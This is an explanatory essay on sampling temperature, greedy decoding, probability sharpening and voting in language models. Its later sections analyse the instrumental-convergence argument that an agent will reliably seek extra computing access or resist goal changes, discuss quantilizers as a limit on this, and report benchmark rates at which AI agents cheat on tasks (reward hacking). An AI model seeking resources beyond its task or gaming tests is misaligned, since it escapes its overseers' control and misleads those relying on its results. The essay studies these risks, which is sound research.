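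Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing the number or version of the graphics chips could also significantly change a model's greedy answers. Reasoning models were especially sensitive, because a rounding difference that changes an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

Rounding matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but those tokens could be "approve" and "reject".

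A developer who wants repeatable output doesn't need temperature zero. SGLang, for example, lets developers attach a seed to each request. The seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so a request at temperature 1 gives the same text every time if the seed is the same and the arithmetic is repeatable.

### Probable tokens and probable texts

Even if the arithmetic is perfectly repeatable, greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose a model can begin its answer with token a, which has a probability of 0.4, or token b, which has 0.6. Only one continuation can follow a, but six equally likely ones can follow b. The text that begins with a therefore has a probability of 0.4, and each text that begins with b has 0.1. Greedy decoding picks b because it is the more probable first token, and so produces a text that is only a quarter as probable as the one that begins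 with a.

Low temperatures cause the same problem less severely. At T = 0.5, the token rule squares each token's probability and rescales the results, so a gets 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 0.31. Whole-text sharpening instead squares the probabilities of complete texts. The text that begins with a then has a weight of 0.16, and the other six have 0.01 each, so a gets 0.16/0.22, or 0.73. In general, whole-text sharpening raises the probability of every complete text to a power α and rescales. For a single token, a power of α has the same effect as a temperature of 1/α.

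| Temperature | Power α | Chance of a, token rule | Chance of a, whole-text sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| towards 0 | towards infinity | towards 0 | towards 1 |

The two methods make opposite choices from the same probabilities. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call it a common misconception that the methods are equivalent, and prove that they aren't. They argue that the difference matters in reasoning, where a token can look promising because it has many continuations, even though each one is improbable.

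Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show exactly what the token rule leaves out. Whole-text sharpening gives each possible next token the weight

p(token)^α × Σ p(continuation | token)^α

where the sum runs over everything that could follow that token. Ordinary temperature uses only the first factor. With α = 2, the sum for a is 1² = 1, and the sum for b is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6. Multiplying gives 0.16 for a and 0.36/6 = 0.06 for b, the same weights as before. At the last token nothing remains to follow, so the two methods agree there.

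Adjusting the token temperature cannot supply the missing factor, because that factor depends on text the model hasn't written yet. Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that the gap between the two sets of odds depends on how spread out each token's continuations are. Ji and colleagues estimate the factor by having the model write sample continuations for each leading candidate.

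### One answer in many wordings

The most probable text may not contain the most probable answer, because an answer's probability can be split among many wordings. Stewart (2016), in *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs*, gives the example of someone who, when asked what day it is, says "I don't know" 30% of the time and names each of the seven days of the week 10% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly names a day 70% of the time at temperature 1. At 0.5, the probability of "I don't know" rises to 0.09/0.16, or 56%, and at zero the model never names a day.

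If the model had first chosen between knowing and not knowing, the same temperature would have had the opposite effect, since squaring 0.7 and 0.3 and rescaling gives an 84.5% chance of naming a day. Stewart considers both calculations natural. The right one depends on whether the user treats the seven weekdays as seven different answers or as seven ways of knowing, and nothing in the model's training determines which.

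Even a change in spelling can affect which text is most probable. Stewart imagines replacing half of the occurrences of "an" in the training text with a new word, "zn", that means the same thing. Each form then has half the probability that "an" had, so "a" more often has a higher probability than either, and words that begin with vowels may become rarer in the model's most probable text.

This failure complicates the repair for the previous one. Suppose that a begins a stock sentence rejecting a refund, and that b leads to six equally likely sentences approving it. The model approves 60% of the time, so approval is its most probable decision. Greedy decoding approves every time, but whole-text sharpening at α = 2 rejects 73% of the time. If the six sentences were unrelated answers instead, whole-text sharpening would favor the most probable answer and greedy decoding would miss it.

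Stewart's remedy is to sort words into categories by meaning, then use one temperature to choose the category and another to choose a word within it. The results on newspaper text differed from those of ordinary sampling but were not clearly better, and Stewart saw no systematic way to extend the method to whole sentences. Majority voting, which ignores wording, achieves much the same for short answers.

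### Probability and value

Language models assign high probability to text that resembles their training data or that earned rewards in training. An option can be probable for either reason without being the best one for the user.

The factory's purchasing system shows how temperature zero can make this worse. The version that leans towards supplier A has an effective temperature of $10 at T = 1 and is evenly split when B is $20 cheaper. If it makes the choice with a single token, lowering the sampling temperature does not change that break-even point. The table shows how much the system loses on average compared with always choosing the cheaper supplier.

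| Cheaper supplier | Average loss at T = 1 | Loss at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A, by $10 | $0.47 | $0 |
| B, by $10 | $7.31 | $10 |
| B, by $19 | $9.97 | $19 |
| B, by $30 | $8.07 | $0 |

At temperature zero, the system makes no mistakes when A is cheaper or when B is more than $20 cheaper. When B is cheaper by less than $20, the system always chooses A by mistake. Whether the factory should prefer temperature zero depends on how often the quotes fall in that range.

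Tomihari and Sato give a general condition for when sharpening helps. They show that whole-text sharpening produces the same model as ideal reward training with a penalty, if the reward is the model's own log-probability for the text and the penalty weight is β = 1/(α − 1). Sharpening therefore rewards a model for writing text to which it already assigns high probability. The effect on the user's real goal depends on the covariance between a text's real value and its log-probability. A small increase in α raises the average value if better texts tend to be more probable, and lowers it if they tend to be less probable.

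### When sharpening works

On reasoning tests, more probable texts are often better. Karan and Du sampled from whole-text probabilities sharpened with α = 4, using three small open models. Sampling exactly would require adding up the sharpened probabilities of every possible text, so they used an approximation, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and then keeps or rejects the new version. Apart from a correction for how likely each version was to be proposed, it always keeps a more probable rewrite, and it keeps one that is half as probable with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6%.

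The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one final answer. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains short programming problems. The last column shows results for copies of the models after reward training on mathematics.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low token temperature | Whole-text sharpening | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
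| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Whole-text sharpening beat low token temperature in every row, so the difference between the two methods matters in practice. In many rows, though, lowering the token temperature alone produced most of the improvement. It accounted for 19 of the 25 points Qwen gained on MATH500. Sharpening's 60-point lead over reward training on HumanEval also partly reflects the fact that the training had made Phi worse at programming.

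Karan and Du found that α = 4 worked best, though results were fairly stable for any value above 2. As α grows without limit, the program keeps only rewrites that increase the text's probability, which is the whole-text equivalent of temperature zero. They say that maximising probability isn't necessarily best for reasoning, even though probability and reasoning quality are correlated. Their method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The approximation by Ji and colleagues is more than ten times faster and gave comparable results.

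### When sharpening hurts

In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) combined whole-text sharpening with voting. They collected eight attempts per problem from each of three open models and compared a plain vote with one that weighted each attempt by p³, where p is the probability of its full text. Sampling already produces each text in proportion to p, so the weighted vote counts it in proportion to p⁴, as sharpening with α = 4 would.

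The weighting lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and test. The table shows the results on competition mathematics. The last column is for SoftSat, a gentler weighting the authors designed.

| Model | One attempt | Plain vote | Sharpened vote | SoftSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4B | 21.5% | 34.1% | 15.7% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2% | 64.7% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 44.2% | 50.2% | 46.4% | 51.6% |

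For Nemotron, the sharpened vote did worse than a single attempt. This is possible because the weights can be extremely unequal. If the natural logarithm of one attempt's probability is 5 higher than another's, its vote counts e¹⁵ (more than three million) times as much. Long chains of reasoning can easily differ by that much, so one attempt may decide the result. Longer texts also tend to have lower total probabilities, so the weights may favour short attempts over good ones. Weighting by raw probability had already hurt accuracy in the original work on majority voting.

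In a case that Yang, Sun and Ma examined closely, sharpening raised the typical share of probability on correct texts from 43% to 46%. But the correct answer went from leading the strongest wrong answer by 13 percentage points to trailing it by 7, because sharpening moved probability from scattered mistakes to both answers and gave more of it to the wrong one. Someone who measured only the chance of drawing a correct text would have seen an improvement.

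The same α also has very different effects on different problems. It hardly changes the odds when the attempts are about equally probable, but it makes the choice nearly certain when they are not. SoftSat therefore uses each attempt's rank instead of its probability, and limits how much more one attempt can count than another. With the settings tested, the limit was about 2.7 times. Across the nine combinations, SoftSat did better than a plain vote in five, tied in one, and lost by at most about one percentage point in the other three. Its largest gain was 1.5 points, so it seems to fix the problem mostly by making the votes nearly equal again.

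Karan and Du measured the quality of a single final answer. Sharpening can improve that quality while reducing the variety of answers available for a vote.

### Two advisers and a stock

Temperature zero is most wasteful in a system that makes several attempts. If all the attempts are the same, a scorer can't pick a better one, and a vote among a hundred of them returns the same answer as the first. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) asked in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* whether a group of erratic advisers can do better than a group of perfectly rational ones.

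In their example, a stock has a 25% chance of rising. Each adviser privately receives a signal, which is always good if the stock is going to rise and good half the time if it is going to fall. The chance of a rise is therefore 40% after a good signal and zero after a bad one. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

Mia is perfectly rational. A rise is never more likely than a fall, so she always recommends selling and earns 0.5 points on average. John follows the quantal response formula with λ = 2.5. He recommends buying 27% of the time after a good signal and 0.7% of the time after a bad one, and earns 0.43 points on average.

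Asking a second Mia adds no information, because she also says "sell" whatever she has seen. Asking a second John helps, because he makes the error of saying "buy" more often after a good signal. Two Johns both recommend buying in about 3% of cases, and the stock then rises 56% of the time. A decision-maker who buys only when both recommend it earns 0.508 points on average, slightly more than with any number of Mias. Following the majority of three Johns earns about 0.511.

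The Mias lose only because they have to reduce what they know to "buy" or "sell". If two Mias revealed their signals instead, the decision-maker could buy whenever both were good. Both signals are good in 44% of cases, the stock rises in 57% of those, and the average result is 0.625 points. Randomness reveals some of the hidden information, but asking for it directly works much better. A system that polls several attempts could similarly collect a probability from each instead of a verdict.

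### The theorem

Huang and colleagues prove two general results for advisers whose signals are independent once the true state is known. One concerns how to combine advice without knowing how reliable the signals are. They measure a rule by its regret, which is how much worse it does than a decision-maker who knows exactly how the signals and the advisers work. Majority voting has the smallest possible worst-case regret if λ is no higher than a threshold g(n) for n advisers. With one or two advisers, this holds for any finite λ. For groups of 3 to 20, the threshold falls as the group grows, so larger groups have to be more erratic for the guarantee to apply. Majority voting can still be the best rule above the threshold, but in the paper's simulations a more complicated rule did better with five highly rational advisers.

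The other result compares erratic advisers with perfectly rational ones. A decision-maker with a single adviser always does best if that adviser is perfectly rational. With two or more, advisers with some finite λ give a better result in some situations than perfectly rational ones. With three or more, a simple majority vote among erratic advisers can beat the best way of combining advice from perfectly rational ones.

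The proof uses the example of Mia and John to show that such situations exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. The simulations add some evidence, since worst-case regret for groups of three and five fell and then rose again as λ increased. Moderately rational groups were therefore safer in the worst case. Neither result shows what happens on an average question.

### Testing the idea on a language model

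Huang and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They described two boxes of red and blue balls, gave the probability of each box and the colour of a ball drawn from one of them, and asked which box the ball came from. The model wrote a brief calculation before it answered. The test covered 400 combinations of probabilities, with 20 answers to each at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

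| Sampling temperature | Fitted λ | Effective temperature, 1/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.5 | 13.25 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 8.93 | 0.112 |

The last column is in points, with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the choice had depended on a single token with fixed logits, doubling the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1 would have doubled the effective temperature. The estimated effective temperature rose by only about half, but the standard errors of the two estimates are about 5.1 and 2.7, so the data are compatible with both a doubling and no change.

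The researchers then took votes among one, three or five answers, on the boxes and on 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Temperature zero did slightly better than the higher temperatures with a single answer, but the higher temperatures did better on both tasks with three or five answers.

These results support the practical advice but fit the theory less well. In the theory each adviser has a private signal, whereas every attempt here was based on the same ball, so voting could cancel mistakes in the calculation but couldn't pool separate observations. If λ had been infinite at temperature zero, the model would always have picked the more probable box, and no vote could have done better on average. If the advantage of voting was real, the greedy answers, though consistent, must sometimes have been the less probable box.

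One of their examples unintentionally shows that voting can make a model less likely to give the answer marked correct. The question asks in what ratio to mix two alloys. The correct ratio, 2:1, is not among the options, and the answer key gives 1:2. At temperature zero, 19 of 20 answers were 2:2. At temperature 1, 4 of 20 were 1:2, so randomness did let the model reach the keyed answer, but the most common answer still did not match the key. A vote among three of those 20 answers would pick 1:2 about 9% of the time, and a vote among five about 3%, compared with 20% for a single answer.

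### More attempts, higher temperature

Randomness is more useful when a reliable scorer picks the best of several attempts, because only one attempt has to be good. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) had Google's small Gemma 2B model solve competition mathematics problems with best-of-n. They looked for the combination of temperature and number of attempts that worked best for each problem. Easy problems needed only a low temperature and few attempts, while hard ones did best with a high temperature and many attempts.

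A simple model shows why. Suppose that at temperature 1, the right answer has log-odds of 2 on three quarters of problems (the easy ones) and −2 on the rest (the hard ones). At temperature T, the log-odds are these values divided by T. A perfect scorer picks the right answer if any attempt contains it.

| Temperature | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
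| 1 | 69% | 85% | 97% |
| 2 | 62% | 92% | 99.8% |

At temperature zero, the system solves every easy problem and no hard ones, no matter how many attempts it makes. Raising the temperature makes the first attempt somewhat less accurate, but later attempts gain far more than the first one loses. The table overstates this benefit because real models have more than two possible answers and become incoherent at high temperatures.

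The test of GPT-5.6 Sol described earlier shows the same trade-off in a recent model. The model's single attempts were most accurate at temperature zero, but when given eight attempts, it solved the most problems at temperature 1.5.

Raising the temperature is a crude way to get variety. Chow and colleagues also trained Gemma to account for the later selection, so that it mixed its best guesses with different approaches that might suit the problem better. With 32 attempts, this raised the share of problems on which the selected answer was right from 26.8% to 30.8%, and the share with at least one right answer from 60% to 67%.

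### The case for deterministic choice

None of this means that a good decision has to be random. If a system picks option i with probability p_i, and that option is worth U_i, its average result is

Σ p_i U_i

For a single decision with correctly specified values, choosing at random never beats taking the best option, because its expected value is an average of the options' values and can't exceed the largest of them. It does worse whenever an inferior option has any chance of being chosen. Anyone who could read the true values from the logits should therefore use temperature zero.

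The same argument applies to several attempts. A random plan for eight attempts is a mixture of definite plans, and at least one of those does as well as the average. A definite plan could, for example, assign a different method to each attempt or give the model the earlier answers that failed. Randomness is useful mainly because separate attempts are made without information about each other and the developer doesn't know in advance which variations will succeed.

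Fixed seeds let a developer have both variety and repeatability. A system could sample eight different lines of reasoning at temperature 1, each with its own fixed seed, and take a majority vote. If the arithmetic is repeatable, the system will give the same answer to the same request every time, so its choice entropy over repeated runs is zero even though its sampling temperature is 1.

The argument assumes that an option's value doesn't depend on whether others can predict the choice. A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose to anyone who notices. The argument also considers only one decision at a time. A purchasing system that always orders from the supplier it currently rates highest may never detect that another has improved, so occasionally ordering from others can be worth the cost.

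### When to use zero

Temperature zero is a sensible setting when the system makes a single attempt, the answer has a short fixed form, and the model's most probable answer is usually right. An example is sorting invoices into five categories that each have a one-token label. Each answer has only one wording, so its probability equals the probability of its token. If the model assigns the correct category a probability of 80%, it will be right every time at temperature zero but only 80% of the time at temperature 1.

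Low temperature needs more caution when answers are long. Google, for example, warns about looping in Gemini 3. Low temperature also doesn't help on every task. In Karan and Du's experiments, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores in mathematics, programming and science, but on a test of general helpfulness the model's score against GPT-4-turbo fell from 7.1% to 5.3%.

Temperature zero is a poor setting for safety-testing a system that will later run at a higher temperature. If the system does something harmful in one run out of 200 at temperature 1, a test at zero may show the harmless behaviour every time.

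## Whether small advantages decide what a system does

Money, computing power and the freedom to change course later are useful, even if only slightly, both to a system that designs bridges and to one that books holidays. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, capable systems will therefore tend to acquire such things, whatever their goals. Effective temperature (τ) matters to this argument because a slight advantage would hardly affect a system's choices at a high τ but would settle nearly all of them at a very low τ.

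Suppose an agent can start a task with the computers it has, or first request access to more. The request raises its chance of finishing the task from 0.80 to 0.81, which is an advantage of 0.01 if the utility index is the probability of success. The claim that the agent will nearly always make the request rests on four premises:

1. The extra access gives an advantage on some utility index, after subtracting its costs.
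2. Training, selection or search lowers the system's effective temperature on that same index.
3. The system has no standing preference against the request that outweighs the advantage.
4. The request is among the options the system considers.

The table shows how often the agent makes the request, first with no standing preference and then with a reluctance of b = −5. With that reluctance and no advantage, the agent would make the request only about once in 150 runs.

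| τ | Makes the request, b = 0 | Makes the request, b = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5025 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.018 |
| 0.002 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | above 0.9999 | 0.993 |

With no standing preference, the advantage barely affects the choice at τ = 0.1 but decides it at τ = 0.001. With the reluctance, the request stays rare until τ nears 0.002, where 0.01/τ equals 5 and cancels the reluctance, leaving an even chance of the request. At τ = 0.001, the request is nearly certain. Someone who tested the system at τ = 0.01 would see the request in fewer than one run in 50 and would have little warning of the near-certainty at 0.001.

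### Advantages and their costs

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the argument, certain means would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time he would rather spend on other things and would probably fail. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also distinguishes these two claims.

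The 0.01 in the example has to be the net advantage, because a low effective temperature magnifies the effect of small disadvantages as much as that of small advantages. If making the request and waiting for a reply lowered the agent's chance of success by 0.012, the net advantage would be −0.002. At τ = 0.0001, the agent would then make the request about once in 500 million runs.

One could reply that these costs shrink as systems become more capable. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

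He then asks what an agent would do if its desires were random. He assigns each possible outcome an independent random value, with the same average for each, and assumes that the agent always takes the act with the highest expected value. Even a slight advantage therefore decides its choice, so its effective temperature on its own index is zero. But for any two acts, the advantage is equally likely to favour either one.

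Some biases appear when there are more than two acts or several stages. The value of an act with uncertain results is an average over many outcomes, so it tends to lie near the middle, while an act with a certain result is more often the best or worst available. In Gallow's example with three acts, the agent would choose them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b, but can first adopt new desires that would make it choose a. The three possible results are a with its present desires, b with its present desires, and a with the new desires. If their values come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent keeps its present desires two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), however, argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that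 instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The last bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. If an agent can take one of five prizes, offered one per day, it will wait on the first day four times out of five, because the best prize is probably still to come. Gallow shows that this bias can make an agent less likely to survive, even though it resembles a desire for power or survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play.

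Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology, and concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption of random desires, which Gallow grants to Bostrom for the sake of argument. Developers train systems for particular tasks, and extra computing power may well help with most of them. Whether it gives a net advantage depends on those tasks, so neither side can settle the question by reasoning about all possible goals.

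### Counting goals

Alexander Turner and others had proved that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) asked whether this tendency requires a perfect optimiser.

In an example based on the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player if he goes left, and he can end up with either an apple or a cherry if he goes right. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so a perfect optimiser survives in the other four.

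Their theorem generalises this count. Suppose the larger set, B, contains n copies of the single outcome, A. For any set of utilities, the orders that make the system more likely to choose B outnumber those that make it more likely to choose A by at least n to one. The proof swaps utilities between outcomes to match each order that favours A with n different orders that favour B.

This holds for optimisers, for systems that minimise utility, for softmax choice at any temperature and for taking the best of k randomly drawn options. It also holds for satisficing, which means choosing at random among all the options above some threshold. (A caption in the paper says that two thirds of the orders favour survival under satisficing too, but the figures above it show two orders that favour survival and four ties. The theorem allows for this.)

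The theorem covers such different rules because it doesn't depend on low temperature. The table shows how often the player survives, calculated by applying the softmax formula to the Pac-Man utilities.

| Temperature | Death is worth 10 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 10 | 49% | 69% | 81% | 67% |
| 100 | 65% | 67% | 68% | 67% |

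The average is exactly two thirds at every temperature, because each outcome receives each utility equally often and two of the three outcomes require survival. Lowering the temperature does make the player's behaviour under each goal more certain. Turner and Tadepalli's count records only which of two probabilities is larger, so a system that favoured B by 50.1% to 49.9% would satisfy it.

The theorem's count of goals also doesn't account for how probable each one is. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing software repairs hasn't drawn a goal at random from the reordered utilities, so a result that holds for two thirds of the orders doesn't necessarily have a two-thirds chance of holding for that agent.

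The paper's exceptions correspond closely to two of the premises. The "stubborn" rule always takes the same option whatever the utilities are, like a system with an unlimited standing preference, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also does not apply to a system that can't find the larger set of options. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so placing a reward elsewhere can't make it leave. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to respond to such rewards. They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to redirect with rewards, and so more subject to the tendency.

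The direction of the tendency depends on whether the system assigns utilities to outcomes or to moves. Suppose it is playing a game and only one of its five available moves avoids death. If it assigns utilities to outcomes, it will tend to survive, because survival leads to more outcomes. If it assigns them to the moves themselves, it will tend to choose one of the other four and die.

Sharadin similarly argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it takes for a means to "promote" a goal. He finds that the existing accounts he examines, such as raising the goal's probability, don't support the argument's conclusion about AI's dangers.

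### What selection responds to

A system can be deterministic in style even when its choices do not depend on their consequences. Suppose a developer trains an agent with a reward model that scores only the clarity and politeness of its messages. After training, the agent might write three short, courteous paragraphs every time but make the request for more computers in half of its runs. Its effective temperature would be very low on the reward model's index and infinite on the index of finished tasks. More training with the same reward model would not make the agent respond to an advantage that the reward model does not score.

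Even a scorer that measures success may respond only weakly to the decision that contributed to it. Suppose half of the agent's attempts include the request, and the system keeps trying until an attempt passes its tests. Attempts with the request pass 81% of the time and the others 80%. Among passing attempts, the share that include the request is

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.80) = 0.503

More retries can't raise this figure. The probability of requesting the extra computers changes by only a third of a percentage point, because most passes have nothing to do with them.

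A defender of the argument can reply that selection needs only a ranking. If a noiseless scorer rated the decisions themselves, the highest-rated one would be chosen however small its lead, as with best-of-n. But the scorer would have to predict that the request helps, rather than rate the outcome of one attempt.

The defender has a better reply in the case of reward training, which can pool the results of many attempts. Telling a pass rate of 81% from one of 80% takes roughly 12,500 attempts of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error. That is many attempts for one system working on one task, but not for a large training run. At the optimum of penalised training, the log-odds of the request shift by the difference in average reward divided by β, however much luck affects individual attempts. If β were 0.001, a difference of 0.01 would shift them by 10. But if a monitor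 also deducted 0.05 for unnecessary access, the same training would make the request extremely rare.

Search while the system is running can also reduce noise. Suppose the agent estimates the value of each option and always takes the one with the higher estimate. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the advantage. Because these errors are random, the agent's choices can vary even though its rule is deterministic.

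| Estimates averaged for each option | Picks the better option | Effective temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 76% | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | below 0.001 |

More search can therefore make a negligible advantage decisive, but it doesn't remove bias in the agent's estimates. If the agent always overrates the benefit of extra computers by 0.02, it will learn to request them reliably even when they do slightly more harm than good.

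A wider search also brings in more options. Suppose the agent makes one estimate for each of 100 options, and one option is better than the rest by 0.01. The agent would pick that option about 1.3% of the time, compared with 1% if all were equal. For the small advantage to decide the outcome, the estimates have to become precise enough to offset the growing number of options.

### How a standing preference fails

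Whether a reluctance of −5 persists through further optimisation depends on what lowers τ. For an agent that makes the request as a one-token choice, with τ = 0.01 and b = −5 at a sampling temperature of 1, the log-odds of the request are −5 + 1 = −4, which is a probability of 1.8%.

Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.1 multiplies the log-odds by ten, to −40, and the agent effectively never makes the request. Majority voting also strengthens the reluctance and the response to value together. If the developer instead reaches τ = 0.001 by training with a penalty weight one tenth as large, the reluctance stays at −5 in the ideal case, because it comes from the reference model. The response to value rises from 1 to 10, so the log-odds become +5 and the agent makes the request 99.3% of the time.

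Selecting among attempts can also override the reluctance. When the advantage is zero, about one attempt in 150 includes the request. If a noiseless scorer ranked those attempts higher, the system would have an even chance of acting on the request with about 100 attempts to choose from, and a 95% chance with about 450. The model's behavior on each attempt would be unchanged, so a tester who examined only single attempts would miss the effect.

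These examples suggest that a developer could train the system to make b more negative or add a penalty for the request to the reward. Lowering the sampling temperature does neither, but it can make the system act more reliably on an existing reluctance.

### A deliberate limit on selection

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to a system that always takes the best option. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top n%. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10%, which makes it a compromise between imitating a person and maximising utility.

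The benefit is a limit on hidden costs. Let q be the share the quantilizer draws from. Keeping only that share and rescaling its probabilities can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the quantilizer takes action a with probability Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. If c(a) is a cost, never negative, that the utility function leaves out, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If people in the agent's position would seize extra computers once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000, however large the advantage. A softmax rule has no such limit, because at a small enough τ any advantage can outweigh any finite reluctance.

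Best-of-n has a similar ceiling, because picking from n attempts can make an action at most n times as likely. A comment on the explainer *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good. The comment also says Taylor's optimality theorem matters because no method can do better than a quantilizer when all anyone knows about the hidden cost is that its average under the base distribution is within some bound.

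The protection comes from the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilizers also tend towards the larger set of outcomes, but for a base distribution that makes every outcome equally likely, so none counts as unusual. Similarly, if a language model makes the request in half of its attempts, a limit of ten times that rate does not restrict how often it can do so.

MIRI notes that quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The limit can weaken over a chain of decisions. Suppose a harmful plan takes five steps, and at each step people would continue it one time in ten. People would then complete the plan once in 100,000 attempts. If continuing is also the highest-rated action at each step, it fills the whole top 10%, and a 0.1-quantilizer that decides step by step will complete the plan every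 time. Applying the limit to whole plans would keep the chance of completing the plan to at most one in 10,000, but the system would have to choose its entire course in advance.

### Reading an average cheating rate

Cheating on a test is a common case of a small advantage competing with a standing preference, because a shortcut may raise the score but training discourages it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents take such shortcuts on ordinary tasks, a behaviour usually called reward hacking. It reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

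Grok's score near 50% could mean that it cheats about half the time in every scenario, or that it is completely predictable and cheats every time in half of them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the agent attempts each variant five times. In the first case, most sets of five runs would mix cheating and honest attempts, while in the second, all five runs in a set would match.

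| What the results would show | Cheats every time in half the scenarios | Cheats half the time in every scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | about 50% | about 50% |
| Choice entropy within a scenario | 0 | 0.69 nats |
| Two runs of one scenario agree | 100% | 50% |
| Scenarios where all five runs agree | 25 of 25 | 1 or 2 of 25 |
| Scenarios with an honest run among the five | about half | about 24 of 25 |

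Running a task again and keeping an honest attempt would nearly always work in the second pattern, provided there was a way to recognise one, but in the first pattern it would never work on the scenarios where the agent cheats.

The headline average can't distinguish these patterns, but rates for each scenario could. Gray Swan (2026) says in its launch announcement that it makes the underlying results public, while according to the tracker's page, the test items stay private to keep them out of training data. Even a rate for each scenario might combine different situations. With one variant per scenario there would be 125 runs, and no whole number of cheating runs out of 125 gives 50.9%, so either some scenarios have several variants or some runs are missing from the total.

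Low averages need the same care, because a model with an average cheating rate of 0.8% could cheat in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet chances to cheat many times a day, so small rates add up. At a uniform 0.8%, an agent that met 100 independent chances would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once. If the cheating were confined to one kind of task, a few users would see it constantly while most never saw it.

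The choice of scenarios also affects the average. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Its rate in Gray Swan's test is 4.1%. The tests may also define or detect cheating differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a model to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the rates as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

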